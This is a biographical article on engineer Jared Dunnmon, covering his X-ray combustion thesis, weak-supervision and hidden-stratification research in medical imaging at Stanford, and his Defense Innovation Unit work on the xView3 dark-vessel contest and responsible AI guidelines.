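# Jared Dunnmon: from machine learning research at Stanford to the Defense Innovation Unit

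## Education and the Stanford postdoctoral fellowship, to 2020

Jared Dunnmon is an American engineer and machine learning researcher. He earned a doctorate in mechanical engineering at Stanford University in 2017 and stayed on as a postdoctoral fellow in computer science, working mainly on ways to train medical-imaging models without labeling the data by hand. From 2020 to 2023, according to his Council on Foreign Relations biography, he was technical director for artificial intelligence at the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the US military. He then became a vice president at the battery company Our Next Energy. According to his biography from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, he is now cofounder and chief scientist of a maritime logistics startup.

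### From energy engineering to X-rays of flames

Dunnmon studied mechanical engineering and economics at Duke University, where he researched small sources of renewable power. The Duke Chronicle's *Road to the Rhodes* (2011) describes his work with the engineering professor Earl Dowell on a device that draws voltage from a vibrating metal beam. He also tested clusters of miniature turbines in a wind tunnel to measure how much power they could draw from irregular winds, such as those between tall buildings. Duke Today (2010) reported that in November 2010 he was one of 32 people chosen from 837 applicants for Rhodes Scholarships, which pay for study at Oxford. He planned at the time to take a master's degree in mathematical modeling, followed by a year of energy policy. He left Oxford with an MBA and an MSc in mathematical modeling and scientific computing.

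Dunnmon also did some policy and business work in these years. *Jared Dunnmon*, a biography that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) published while he was a doctoral student, mentions an internship on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and consulting for a solar energy company in Tanzania. The consulting was presumably the same job as the solar electrification work at Offgrid Electric listed in his Defense Innovation Unit biography. That biography also lists cybersecurity work at CSIS.

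Dunnmon's doctoral thesis, *Development of X-ray absorption diagnostics for gas-phase reacting flows* (2017), describes a way to measure temperature inside porous media burners. These burn fuel inside a block of ceramic foam, which allows leaner mixtures and lower emissions than an open flame. But the ceramic hides the flame from cameras, and a probe pushed into it disturbs the combustion. Dunnmon instead mixed krypton, which absorbs X-rays well, into the fuel and air and put the burner in a CT scanner. Hot gas is less dense than cold gas, so it holds less krypton and absorbs less, and the temperature can be calculated from the absorption. He tried the method first on a plain jet of krypton, then on an open Bunsen flame, and finally inside the ceramic, where he compared the results with thermocouple readings.

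Matthias Ihme of the mechanical engineering department supervised the thesis. Notes for a 2022 episode of the AI in Business Podcast, *AI in Defense, Use-Cases and Adoption*, wrongly describe the degree as a PhD in artificial intelligence. The work did bring him close to medical imaging, however. *An investigation of internal flame structure in porous media combustion* (Dunnmon, Sobhani and colleagues, 2016), a paper on the burner scans, had two authors from Stanford's radiology department.

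### The fellowship and the radiologists

The Intelligence Community Postdoctoral Research Fellowship funded Dunnmon's change of field. According to ORISE, which takes the applications, the program began in 2000 and supports unclassified basic research of interest to US intelligence agencies, mostly with money from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Applicants submit a proposal on a posted research topic, and fellows work with one adviser at the host institution and another from the intelligence community. Appointments last two years, according to Harvard Medical School's guide to the program. Dunnmon's topic does not appear in any of his official biographies.

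His research adviser was Christopher Ré, a computer scientist at the Stanford AI Lab. Stanford DAWN, a research project on machine learning systems, lists Dunnmon in Ré's group under Snorkel, the group's software for producing training data.

The medical side of Dunnmon's work came from Stanford's radiologists. Matthew Lungren and Daniel Rubin worked with him on both of the studies described later in this section. Lungren joined the radiology faculty in 2014 and cofounded the university's center for AI in medical imaging, and Rubin held posts in radiology and biomedical data science. Curtis Langlotz coauthored the earlier study, on chest radiographs. Dunnmon, Lungren and Bhavik Patel also worked with many other coauthors on a detector for abnormalities in leg X-rays (2019) and on PENet, a model for finding blood clots in the lungs on CT scans (2020). Both appear in csauthors' *Jared Dunnmon*,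 a bibliography with at least 32 of his papers from 2017 to 2025.

### What labels buy

A model that classifies X-rays as normal or abnormal learns from example images, each paired with an answer called a training label. To test the model, researchers run it on images that were not used in training and compare its output with experts' judgments.

Two measures recur in this work, sensitivity and AUC. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model catches. If 20 of 100 patients have a hemorrhage and the model flags 15 of those 20, its sensitivity is 75%. Sensitivity depends on the score threshold for flagging a patient, and a model whose threshold is so low that it flags everybody has a sensitivity of 100% but is useless. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the model gives a random positive case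 a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

In *Assessment of Convolutional Neural Networks for Automated Classification of Chest Radiographs* (*Radiology*, 2018), Dunnmon, Yi and colleagues tested how many labeled images a model needs to reach a good AUC. They collected 216,431 frontal chest X-rays from 1998 to 2012, each labeled normal or abnormal by the attending radiologist at the time of reading. They trained convolutional neural networks, the standard image models of the time, on different amounts of this data and tested them on 533 images that expert radiologists had labeled separately.

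The network's AUC was 0.84 with 2,000 training images, 0.95 with 20,000, and 0.96 with 200,000. Out of 100 random pairs of one abnormal and one normal image, it put 16 in the wrong order at the smallest training size, 5 at the next, and 4 at the largest. The improvement from 20,000 to 200,000 images was not statistically significant. Averaging the network's score with the radiologist's original label gave an AUC of 0.98, higher than the network's alone, so the two must have been making partly different mistakes.

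The result is encouraging for a hospital with tens of thousands of labeled images, but these labels were a by-product of routine care, and few other tasks come with similar ones. The network also failed to generalize reliably to abnormalities outside the chest diseases that dominated its training, an early sign of the problem later named hidden stratification, which Dunnmon worked on from 2019. *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks* (2020), a follow-up by another group, added a test on images from outside the source hospital.

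### Weak supervision, step by step

Weak supervision replaces expensive, careful labels with many cheap, imperfect ones. Ré's group had been developing the idea before Dunnmon arrived, and he was not an author of *Snorkel* (2017), the paper that introduced the group's software. *Snorkel* describes a two-day workshop where biomedical researchers learned to write rules for labeling news articles. Their models matched or beat models trained on hand-labeled data.

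The procedure has four steps:

1. Experts write labeling functions, short programs that look at an example and vote on its label or abstain. One might vote "abnormal" whenever a radiology report contains a word beginning with "pneumo". This will also fire on "no pneumothorax", which is why the votes are noisy.
2. The software runs all the functions over a large pile of unlabeled examples and estimates how accurate each one is from how often they agree.
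3. It combines the votes on each example into one probability, giving more weight to the more accurate functions.
4. A final model, such as a neural network, trains on those probabilities.

The second step works even though nobody has given the software any right answers, and a small example shows why. If three yes-or-no functions, A, B and C, are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time and make mistakes independently, their accuracies determine how often they agree. A and B agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. By the same calculation, A and C agree 66% of the time, and B and C 62%.

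We can double each rate and subtract 1, so that a coin flip is 0 and perfection is 1. The accuracies become a = 0.8 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C.

| Pair | Agreement | Rescaled | Product of the two a's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 74% | 0.48 | 0.8 × 0.6 |
| A and C | 66% | 0.32 | 0.8 × 0.4 |
| B and C | 62% | 0.24 | 0.6 × 0.4 |

Each rescaled agreement rate is the product of two rescaled accuracies, so someone who knows only the agreement rates has three equations with three unknowns. Multiplying the two rates that involve A and dividing by the third cancels B and C and leaves the square of A's rescaled accuracy. That accuracy is therefore √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8. Without the rescaling, A is right 90% of the time. The same method gives rescaled accuracies of 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C.

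This is the triplet method from *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a paper from Ré's group that Dunnmon did not co-write. It is the easiest version to follow, but his own papers use a different one.

The accuracies change the labels. Suppose yes and no are equally common overall, and A votes yes on an example while B and C vote no. A majority vote would label it no. Weighting the votes by accuracy gives odds of yes to no of 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 to 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 54 to 56, so the probability of yes is 49%. The final model then trains on that example as nearly a toss-up, so the example has little effect. If all three vote yes, the probability of yes is almost 99%.

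These calculations rest on three assumptions. First, the functions must make their errors independently once the true label is fixed. If C were a copy of B, the two would agree 100% of the time, and the formula would give both an accuracy of 100% and lower A's from 90% to 74%. Second, in this simple form, each function must be equally accurate on yes cases and no cases. Otherwise the functions' errors rise and fall together with the true label, and the products no longer hold. Third, the functions must be better than chance, at least on the whole. Reversing every vote leaves the agreement rates unchanged, so those rates cannot distinguish three good functions from three that are reliably wrong.

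Real sets of rules routinely break the first assumption, because people write several rules around the same words. *Training Complex Models with Multi-Task Weak Supervision* (Ratner, Hancock and colleagues, 2018), which lists Dunnmon third of its six authors, presents a system for a more general case, Snorkel MeTaL. The user supplies a map of which functions depend on each other. The software computes the covariance matrix of the votes (a table of how strongly each pair varies together) and inverts it. If the true labels were visible, the corresponding part of the inverse would have a zero for every pair the map marks as independent. The inverse computed from the votes alone differs from this only by a term zzᵀ, where z is a list of unknown numbers that determines the accuracies. Each independent pair therefore fixes the product of two entries of z, much as each agreement rate does in the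 three-function example, and the software searches for the z that fits all these products.

MeTaL also handles functions that label at different levels of detail. A rule that identifies doctors also implicitly identifies persons, so it can be checked against a rule that only separates persons from organizations. On three text-sorting problems, final models trained this way averaged 71.8% accuracy, against 67.7% for the group's earlier method, which treated each level separately, and 65.0% for a majority vote. The paper's largest gain, 20.2 points over ordinary supervised training, is less impressive because that training used only 200 to 350 hand-labeled examples. On the one medical problem, sorting radiology reports by urgency, the gain over a majority vote was 2.4 points.

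### Rules over reports, a model over images

A few lines of code can't recognize a brain hemorrhage in a CT scan, but rules for the written report that comes with a hospital scan are easy enough to write. *Cross-Modal Data Programming Enables Rapid Medical Machine Learning* (Dunnmon, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that uses these reports. Clinicians write labeling functions that read the report, and the resulting probabilities become the training labels for a model that takes only the image as input. Once trained, the model doesn't need a report, so it can sort scans before any doctor has read them. The journal *Patterns* published the final version in April 2020 (Dunnmon, Ratner and colleagues, 2020); the figures given here are from the March 2019 preprint.

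According to the preprint's statement of contributions, Dunnmon was one of four people who conceived the study and one of four who wrote the code and ran the experiments. He also helped develop the labeling functions. He and Alexander Ratner, joint first authors, wrote the manuscript.

The clinicians had little to do. In the head CT experiment, for example, a single radiology trainee wrote seven functions in under eight hours, checking them against about 200 labeled reports. The software applied the functions to the reports of 4,000 scans. A neural network then trained on the scans themselves, using 32 slices of each and learning which slices to weight most heavily. The other three tasks were sorting chest X-rays and knee X-rays into normal and abnormal, and detecting the onset of seizures in electroencephalograms (EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity).

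For each task the researchers trained the same kind of network on a full hand-labeled set and on a tenth of it, and compared both with the network trained on the rules:

| Task | Rules | Full hand-labeled set | Rules against the full set | Rules against a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 20 | 50,000 images | no significant difference | better |
| Knee X-ray | 18 | 30,000 images | worse | no significant difference |
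| Head CT | 7 | 4,000 scans | no significant difference | better |
| Seizure onset | 11 | 30,000 signals | worse | no significant difference |

On average, the rule-trained models came within 3.75 points of AUC (on a scale of 100) of models trained on the full hand-labeled sets, and beat models trained on a tenth of the labels by 8.5 points. They also improved as the researchers added unlabeled examples, which required no further work from the clinicians. The theory predicts this improvement because its bound on the error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so quadrupling the examples halves the bound.

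The time saved is large. At the usual reading speed of 1 minute 38 seconds per chest X-ray, labeling 50,000 would take about 1,360 hours. Labeling 30,000 EEG signals at 12.5 minutes each would take 6,250 hours, or roughly three working years.

Some of the comparisons are weaker than they appear in the table. A finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence of equality when the test is small. The head CT evaluation used 340 scans, only 39 of which showed a hemorrhage, and half of the 340 were set aside for tuning. The hand labels for the CT training scans came from a person reading the reports, not the images, so both models in that comparison learned from the same text. For the seizure task, the team also had to train a small separate model on hand-labeled clips to pick out likely moments of onset, because an EEG report covers a long recording and does not mark when a seizure begins.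 All the data came from one hospital, as Dunnmon and colleagues acknowledge, and every task was a yes-or-no question. The study does establish that a day of a specialist's time spent on rules could replace months of labeling where good reports exist.

Newer methods have since replaced the techniques used in both studies. By 2025 and 2026, research groups commonly used large language models to extract labels from the reports, or trained large models directly on images paired with their full reports. They kept expert hand-labeling mainly for test sets. Lungren's current research, according to Stanford University's *Matthew Lungren*, is on such general-purpose medical models and on how AI performs in clinical practice.

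The Snorkel project also grew into a company, Snorkel AI, and CISAC lists Dunnmon as a member of the company's early team. His role and dates there are unclear. Snorkel AI's page about him covers the fellowship and his time at DIU but doesn't mention a job at the company.

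## Finding failures that average scores conceal, 2019 to 2022

Hidden stratification occurs when a labeled class contains unlabeled subclasses on which a model may do much worse than its average score suggests. For example, the network in Dunnmon's 2018 chest X-ray study did much worse on fractures than on other abnormalities. In 2019, Dunnmon began working on the problem with Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist at the University of Adelaide.

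Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) released a short first version of their paper as a preprint. The full version, *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020), appeared at ACM CHIL, a conference on machine learning in health. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon were equal first authors. Their co-authors were Dunnmon's adviser, Ré, and Gustavo Carneiro of the Australian Institute for Machine Learning, one of Oakden-Rayner's doctoral supervisors. In the thesis *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (2021), Oakden-Rayner estimated that the first authors each did 40% of the work and the other two 10% each.

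### How an average hides a failure

Suppose 80 of 100 cases of a disease are easy to spot and 20 are hard. A model that catches 95% of the easy cases and 50% of the hard ones finds 76 easy cases and 10 hard ones, so its overall sensitivity is 86%. A model that caught 86% of both kinds would get the same score.

The score also depends on the mix of cases. At a hospital where 80 of 100 cases were hard, the first model would find 19 easy cases and 40 hard ones, so its sensitivity would drop to 59%.

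This matters in medicine because the dangerous forms of a disease are often the rare ones. In a blog post, *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon imagine a cancer with an aggressive subtype that makes up 5% of cases. A model that missed all of these and caught everything else would have a sensitivity of 95%, the same as a doctor who missed only slow-growing tumors. Doctors' training focuses disproportionately on the dangerous subtype, but a model trained on the single label "cancer" gets no information about which mistakes are most harmful.

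### Three ways to look for hidden subclasses

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three methods that work on the test images, so no one has to relabel the much larger training set.

In schema completion, experts list the subclasses in advance and label the test images with them. This gives separate scores only for the subclasses the experts thought of. The labeling is slow, and a new treatment that changes how patients' scans look can make the list out of date.

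In error auditing, an expert looks through the model's mistakes for patterns. This takes less work and can reveal an unexpected subclass, but the expert has to notice the pattern by eye and may well overlook a rare subclass.

Algorithmic measurement uses software to search for subclasses on which a model performs poorly. Before a neural network classifies an image, it turns the image into a list of numbers called features. A clustering program groups images with similar features, and researchers check whether the model makes more errors in some groups than in others. A person still has to work out what the images in a group with more errors have in common. The method fails if the subclasses have nearly the same features.

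### Dolphins, chest drains and hip fractures

The team began with CIFAR-100, a public set of 60,000 everyday images in 20 broad classes, each with five labeled subclasses. They trained a network using only the broad class labels. Its accuracy could be more than 30 percentage points lower on the worst subclass than on the broad class as a whole. When they removed 75% of the dolphin images from the training data, accuracy fell by 4 points on marine mammals as a whole and by 14 on dolphins. When a quarter of the mountain images had wrong labels, accuracy fell by 5 points on the broad class that includes mountains and by 17 on mountains themselves.

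The medical experiments covered three kinds of X-ray:

| Task | Measure | Overall | A weak subclass | A strong subclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | AUC | 0.87 | 0.77 (no chest drain) | 0.94 (chest drain) |
| Hip fracture | Sensitivity | 0.981 | 0.900 (subtle) | 1.000 (moderately displaced) |
| Bones and joints, normal or abnormal | AUC | 0.91 | 0.76 (degenerative joint disease) | 0.98 (metal implants) |

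The collapsed-lung model was a public reproduction of a well-known Stanford system. Oakden-Rayner reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. Oakden-Rayner then labeled the test images for drains and found them in 80% of the collapsed-lung cases. A drain is a spurious correlate, a feature that is correlated with the label but isn't part of the disease. Patients with drains are already being treated, so they gain little from an alert. The model's positive predictions were correct 90% of the time for these patients, but only 60% of the time for patients without drains.

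The three AUCs are slightly inconsistent. If they were all calculated with the same negative images, the overall AUC would be the weighted average of the other two, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.91. The calculations probably used somewhat different images, but the difference between the subclasses is large either way.

The hip fracture result is weaker. The test set had 643 fractures, only 38 of them subtle, so a sensitivity of 0.900 on the subtle fractures means the model missed about four. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant at the threshold chosen for the model, but the AUCs of the subclasses did not differ significantly.

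Poor labels were part of the problem on the bone and joint X-rays. The original radiologists had marked as abnormal only 60% of the images in which Oakden-Rayner saw degenerative joint disease. According to Oakden-Rayner's thesis, many of the radiologists may have taken "normal" to mean normal for the patient's age. The model detected metal implants best, probably because metal is so bright on an X-ray, even though implants appeared in only 11% of the abnormal images and their labels were less accurate than those for fractures.

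Clustering worked on the chest X-rays, where 17% of the collapsed-lung cases in the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group. It failed on the bone and joint X-rays, where 29% of one group and 26% of the other had implants, and 12% and 8% had degenerative disease.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought the bone and joint result was unlikely to matter to patients, because degenerative disease is rarely urgent or unexpected. The collapsed-lung result worried them far more, because a regulator could approve such a model on its overall score without learning that it did worst on untreated patients. They recommended that regulators refuse to certify models that have not passed careful testing for hidden stratification.

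Labeling every subclass would be too expensive, so in their post Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon suggested that professional bodies choose a few "subsets of concern" for each task, meaning subclasses that are dangerous to miss and that a model is likely to get wrong. The developer of a collapsed-lung detector, for example, would have to report its performance on patients without drains. They called the proposal "no panacea" and wanted experts to keep checking models after deployment, which the Defense Innovation Unit's Responsible AI Guidelines also discuss. They still thought high-risk systems needed randomized trials, but saw no regulator seriously considering such trials.

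### Training for the worst-off subclass

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020), a paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS, introduced a method called George. It was intended both to find subclasses on which a model performed poorly and to improve the model's performance on them.

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, a measure of error, over all n examples:

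(1/n) × (sum of the losses on all examples)

A rare subclass hardly affects this sum. If it makes up 1% of the data, a model can get all of it wrong and lose only one point of accuracy. An existing method, group distributionally robust optimization (GDRO), instead computes the average loss within each group and minimizes the largest one:

max over groups g of (1/n_g) × (sum of the losses on the examples in g)

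Here n_g is the number of examples in group g. The training therefore concentrates on whichever group is doing worst. But GDRO needs to know which group each example belongs to, and with hidden stratification nobody does. George guesses the groups in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary model on the broad classes.
2. Cluster the model's features within each class, and treat each cluster as a subclass.
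3. Train a new model with GDRO, using the clusters as groups.

The second step should work because a model would have to do equally well on two subclasses with exactly the same features. If its performance differs, the features must differ to some degree, and the larger the difference in performance, the easier the subclasses should be to separate.

The team tested George on four public datasets. The table shows performance on the worst subclass, measured as percent accuracy for every dataset except skin lesions. For skin lesions, it shows AUC on a scale of 0 to 100 for benign cases that needed a biopsy.

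| Task | Ordinary training | George | GDRO with the true subclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds or water birds | 63.3 | 76.2 | 90.7 |
| Handwritten digits, below 5 or not | 93.9 | 95.7 | 96.8 |
| Blond or not blond | 40.3 | 53.7 | 89.3 |
| Benign or malignant skin lesion | 87.5 | 87.6 | 87.5 |

George improved performance on the worst subclass in three of the four tasks, while lowering overall accuracy by no more than 1.6 points. The gain of up to 22 points in the paper's abstract comes from a more favorable setup for the bird task, in which the images used to choose the final version of the model contained a larger share of rare combinations, such as water birds on land, than the training images did. The group's blog post, *Addressing Hidden Stratification* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020), lists the best variant for each task, which makes the method look stronger. It gives 83.3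 for the birds and 87.3 for hair color, where the team got better clusters by using features from a general image model. Those features gave worse results on the other tasks.

The only medical dataset was the skin lesions, and there George found the problem but didn't fix it. About half of the benign images contained a brightly colored patch, which made them easy to classify. The clusters separated images with patches from those without, although no label mentioned patches. In 70% of runs they also separated out benign lesions that had been so hard to diagnose that doctors had ordered a biopsy. The ordinary model's AUC was 0.957 overall but only 0.875 on these lesions. Retraining barely changed that figure and lowered the overall AUC to 0.927. GDRO with the true subclasses didn't help either, so bad guesses about the groups can't explain the failure. The clusters were still useful as a warning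 that a threshold chosen from the overall score would work badly on the difficult cases.

### Putting errors into words

*Domino*, a 2022 ICLR conference paper by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, presented a method that finds clusters of errors and describes them, because a cluster is not much use to a doctor who can't tell what its images have in common. Dunnmon was by then at the Defense Innovation Unit. According to the paper's statement of contributions, he helped conceive the study and design the experiments, while others wrote the code and ran the experiments.

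Domino takes its features from a separate model trained on pairs of images and texts, such as CLIP, which gives similar lists of numbers to an image and a phrase that describes it. Domino then groups images using these features, the correct labels, and the predictions of the model under examination, so the images in a group tend to look alike and share a type of error. To describe a group, it averages the features of the images and subtracts the average for their class, which leaves whatever is unusual about the group. It then searches thousands of phrases for the one that best matches the result. If a bird detector wrongly reported birds in photographs of empty sky, the best phrase should be something like "sky".

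To test Domino, the team built 1,235 cases with a known weak group that was rare, often mislabeled, or missing a cue that usually went with the label. The cases included everyday photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, and used either real trained models or simulated predictions. Domino found the right group in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, its top phrase was the group's name or a synonym for 35% of rare groups, 39% of mislabeled ones and 41% of those that depended on a cue.

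It missed nearly two-thirds of the groups, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warned that a tool like this could give users a false sense of security. It did especially well on rare and mislabeled groups in photographs, where it was about twice as accurate as George's clustering. On groups that depended on a cue, as in the chest drain failure, it did worse than sorting the images into correct detections, false alarms, misses and correct rejections.

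For real models trained on photographs, features from outside models beat the examined model's own features by nearly 15 points on average, but the gap was much smaller when the weak group depended on a cue. A model that relies on a cue has to represent it, so its features separate images with the cue from those without it. This is probably why clustering in the 2019 work found the chest drains but not the diseased joints.

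### Later research

Other researchers have since adopted both the term and this kind of testing. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* (2022) uses the term in its advice on testing pathology software, and calls for separate results on relevant subsets. Oakden-Rayner continued to work on auditing models for errors. A hip fracture model that could outperform specialists still made unexpected and potentially harmful errors, according to the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022).

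The subclass on which a model performs poorly is often defined by something other than demographics. In breast X-rays, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* (2025) found more missed abnormalities among cases of architectural distortion, where the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape. Race and breast density were not significantly associated with misses, although density did affect false alarms.

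Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), using a simplified version of Domino that forms groups without the correct labels. They applied it to a model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. The model was about 90% accurate on most groups, but the method consistently found some where the model's accuracy was below 60%. Sorting the same patients by 20 recorded attributes, including age and sex, revealed no group with accuracy that low, and the low-accuracy groups the method found did not match those attributes.

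Part of that difference may come from the method, because it groups images partly by the model's predictions and can gather many false alarms in one group when a disease is rare. In a second test, on skin lesions, the model was 5% accurate on a group of 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones, so it had called nearly all the benign lesions malignant. But the method can also find real weaknesses. When Bissoto and colleagues created known weak groups by adding artificial marks to X-rays, the method recovered them.

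Clustering can also miss a failure if the features leave out its cause. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, point out that networks learn to ignore variation irrelevant to their task, such as differences between X-ray machines. If this variation still causes errors, the features may not show it. This is consistent with the reasoning behind George, since features can differ by too little for a clustering program to detect.

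Halimi and colleagues therefore clustered the images themselves by their relative amounts of fine and coarse detail. They measured this with a Fourier transform, which breaks an image into patterns of different frequencies. The AUC varied more between these clusters than between random groups of the same size and mix of labels, sometimes nearly twice as much. However, visible or demographic differences did not readily explain the variation, so a hospital could use the clusters to decide which images to distrust, but not to learn why.

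Many hospitals don't have the patient records needed to check subgroups. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, address this with CAPRA, a system that predicts attributes such as age bracket, sex and image quality from the image. It corrects the predicted probabilities using a small set of images with real records, then uses the corrected probabilities to define groups for testing or further training. On retinal photographs, records for only 2% to 5% of the data were enough to get most of the benefit.

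The team combined CAPRA with five existing training methods on retinal, skin and chest images. Accuracy on the worst group rose in 14 of the 15 combinations, and balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, rose in 11. In the one exception, accuracy on the worst group fell from 77.7% to 74.5% for the method that had been best on chest X-rays. Li and colleagues caution that the predicted attributes are not a substitute for real records. CAPRA also shares the main weakness of labeling subclasses in advance, which is that someone has to choose the attributes. For example, it would test patients without chest drains separately only if someone had listed drains as an attribute.

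## Technical director at the Defense Innovation Unit, 2020 to 2023

As technical director for artificial intelligence and machine learning at the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), Dunnmon helped military offices frame problems that AI might solve, evaluated the companies that offered to solve them, and oversaw the projects that followed. The Pentagon set up DIU in 2015, according to the defense news site C4ISRNET.

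Dunnmon described the unit's purchasing process in an interview with Federal News Network. DIU finds a military office with a need and publishes a brief description of the problem. Companies bid, including many that don't usually work for the military, and within months DIU signs contracts with the ones it chooses. Those companies then have one to two years to build and test a prototype. If the prototype meets the military office's criteria for success, the Department of Defense (DoD) can buy it more widely. The contracts are "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from many of the usual procurement rules.

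Dunnmon also helped found the Office of Emerging Capabilities Policy, in the Pentagon's policy branch. *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* quotes the office's director, Michael Horowitz, on the changes "we made" in 2023 to the Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons.

### xView3 and the ships that don't broadcast

From August to November 2021, DIU and the nonprofit Global Fishing Watch ran the xView3 contest. Like DIU's other projects, it started from a problem statement, but it offered $150,000 in prizes instead of prototype contracts. Competitors had to find ships in satellite radar images, including ships that were not broadcasting their position. About 1,900 people from 67 countries registered. *xView3-SAR* (Paolo, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives a slightly higher figure of over 2,000 competitors. Dunnmon is the last of the paper's eight authors.

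Many ships carry a transmitter for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts their location. Some ships don't have to carry one, and others switch it off to fish illegally. Paolo and colleagues cite an estimate that illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing accounts for more than 20% of the world's catch, and the fleets behind the largest recent offenses mostly did not use AIS. Satellite cameras can't see these "dark" vessels at night or through cloud, but synthetic aperture radar (SAR) can, because it sends out its own radio waves and records the echoes. The contest used free images from Europe's two Sentinel-1 satellites, each of which passes over most coastal waters every 12 days.

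Finding a ship in a radar image is still difficult. The average image in the dataset has over 700 million pixels and covers about 44,000 square kilometers, roughly the area of Denmark. Most of the ships are under 40 meters long, and the radar can't resolve details smaller than about 20 meters, so they appear as a few bright pixels. A rock or a wind turbine can look much the same. Even experts often can't tell a fishing vessel from another kind of ship.

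Hand labeling alone would therefore not have been enough. The team combined several imperfect sources of labels, much as Dunnmon and his Stanford colleagues had done with medical images:

1. Software picked out spots much brighter than the sea around them, and a neural network removed likely noise.
2. A matching program linked these spots to AIS broadcasts. Ships rarely broadcast at the exact moment a satellite passes, so the program used each ship's positions before and after to estimate which spot it was.
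3. For the matched ships, official registries and a model of ships' movements supplied the type of vessel, including whether it was a fishing boat.
4. Professional labelers marked objects by eye in 437 of the 991 images and rated their own confidence.

This produced labels for 243,018 objects. Both the software and the labelers marked 39.1% of them, the labelers alone 33.4%, and the software alone 27.5%. The team gave each label a confidence level based largely on whether the software and the labelers agreed. The 554 training images had only automatic labels, while the images for tuning and testing also had human ones.

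### Scores and their limits

The contest had five tasks. Competitors had to find all the human-made objects in an image, find those within two kilometers of shore, separate ships from fixed structures such as oil platforms, separate fishing vessels from other ships, and estimate each object's length.

The first four tasks used the F1 score, which penalizes both missed objects and false alarms. If an image contains 100 objects and a model reports 100, of which 77 are real, its F1 score is 0.77. For length, the score was 1 minus the average percentage error. The organizers combined the five scores as follows:

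overall = all objects × (1 + near shore + ship or structure + fishing or not + length) / 5

Multiplying by the first score meant a model couldn't make up for missed ships by classifying the others well. The winner would have scored only 0.77 overall even with perfect scores on the other four tasks.

| Task | Winning model | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| All objects | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| Near shore | 0.53 | 0.13 |
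| Ship or structure | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Fishing or not | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Length | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Overall | 0.62 | 0.19 |

The winner's overall score was more than three times that of the reference model, but the organizers had supplied that model as a starting point for competitors, not as a strong baseline. For example, it did not seriously estimate length. Paolo and colleagues write that the contest's models outperform standard methods, but their results table has no score for the usual ship-detection software, which looks for unusually bright spots.

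The models also had to run on modest hardware, because the agencies that look for illegal fishing often have little computing power. Each had to process a full image in under 15 minutes on a computer with one graphics processor. The winning model took about 13 minutes.

All the models did poorly near the shore, where rocks and radar echoes from land resemble ships. The training labels probably made this worse, because the automatic detector that produced them also did poorly there. The third-place model did worse near shore than the fourth and fifth but still beat them overall. The organizers reported near-shore scores separately, which revealed a weakness that the overall score would have hidden, much as Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon had recommended for medical AI.

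The fishing score has a more serious limitation because its labels came from AIS data, so the contest could test models only on ships that had broadcast their position. About 27% of the ships in the final test images had a fishing label. The score of 0.84 is therefore little evidence of how well the model recognizes dark fishing vessels, which were the reason for the contest. If those vessels tend to be smaller or built differently, the model could do much worse on them.

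The organizers released the code of the top five models and all the data except the final test set. According to Paolo and colleagues, governments and nonprofits were using tools based on the contest by 2022, though the paper has no figures on how many illegal vessels they found. Other researchers have since used the data, including for the fishing-detection system in *FAD-SAR* (2024).

### From five principles to three worksheets

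In February 2020 the DoD adopted five ethical principles for AI. Smith (2022), in *DoD Responsible AI (RAI) Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, gives the full text, which in short is:

- **Responsible:** DoD personnel use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI.
- **Equitable:** The department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
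- **Traceable:** The relevant staff understand the technology, and others can audit its methods, data and design.
- **Reliable:** Each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness in those uses throughout its life.
- **Governable:** Staff can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can switch off a system that misbehaves.

Dunnmon told Federal News Network that there was a wide gap between these principles and the concrete steps a project should take. Companies had been asking DIU what the principles required of them. DIU began working on an answer in March 2020 and tested drafts on its own projects. On November 15, 2021, it released the Responsible AI Guidelines, a report with one worksheet each for the planning, development and deployment phases.

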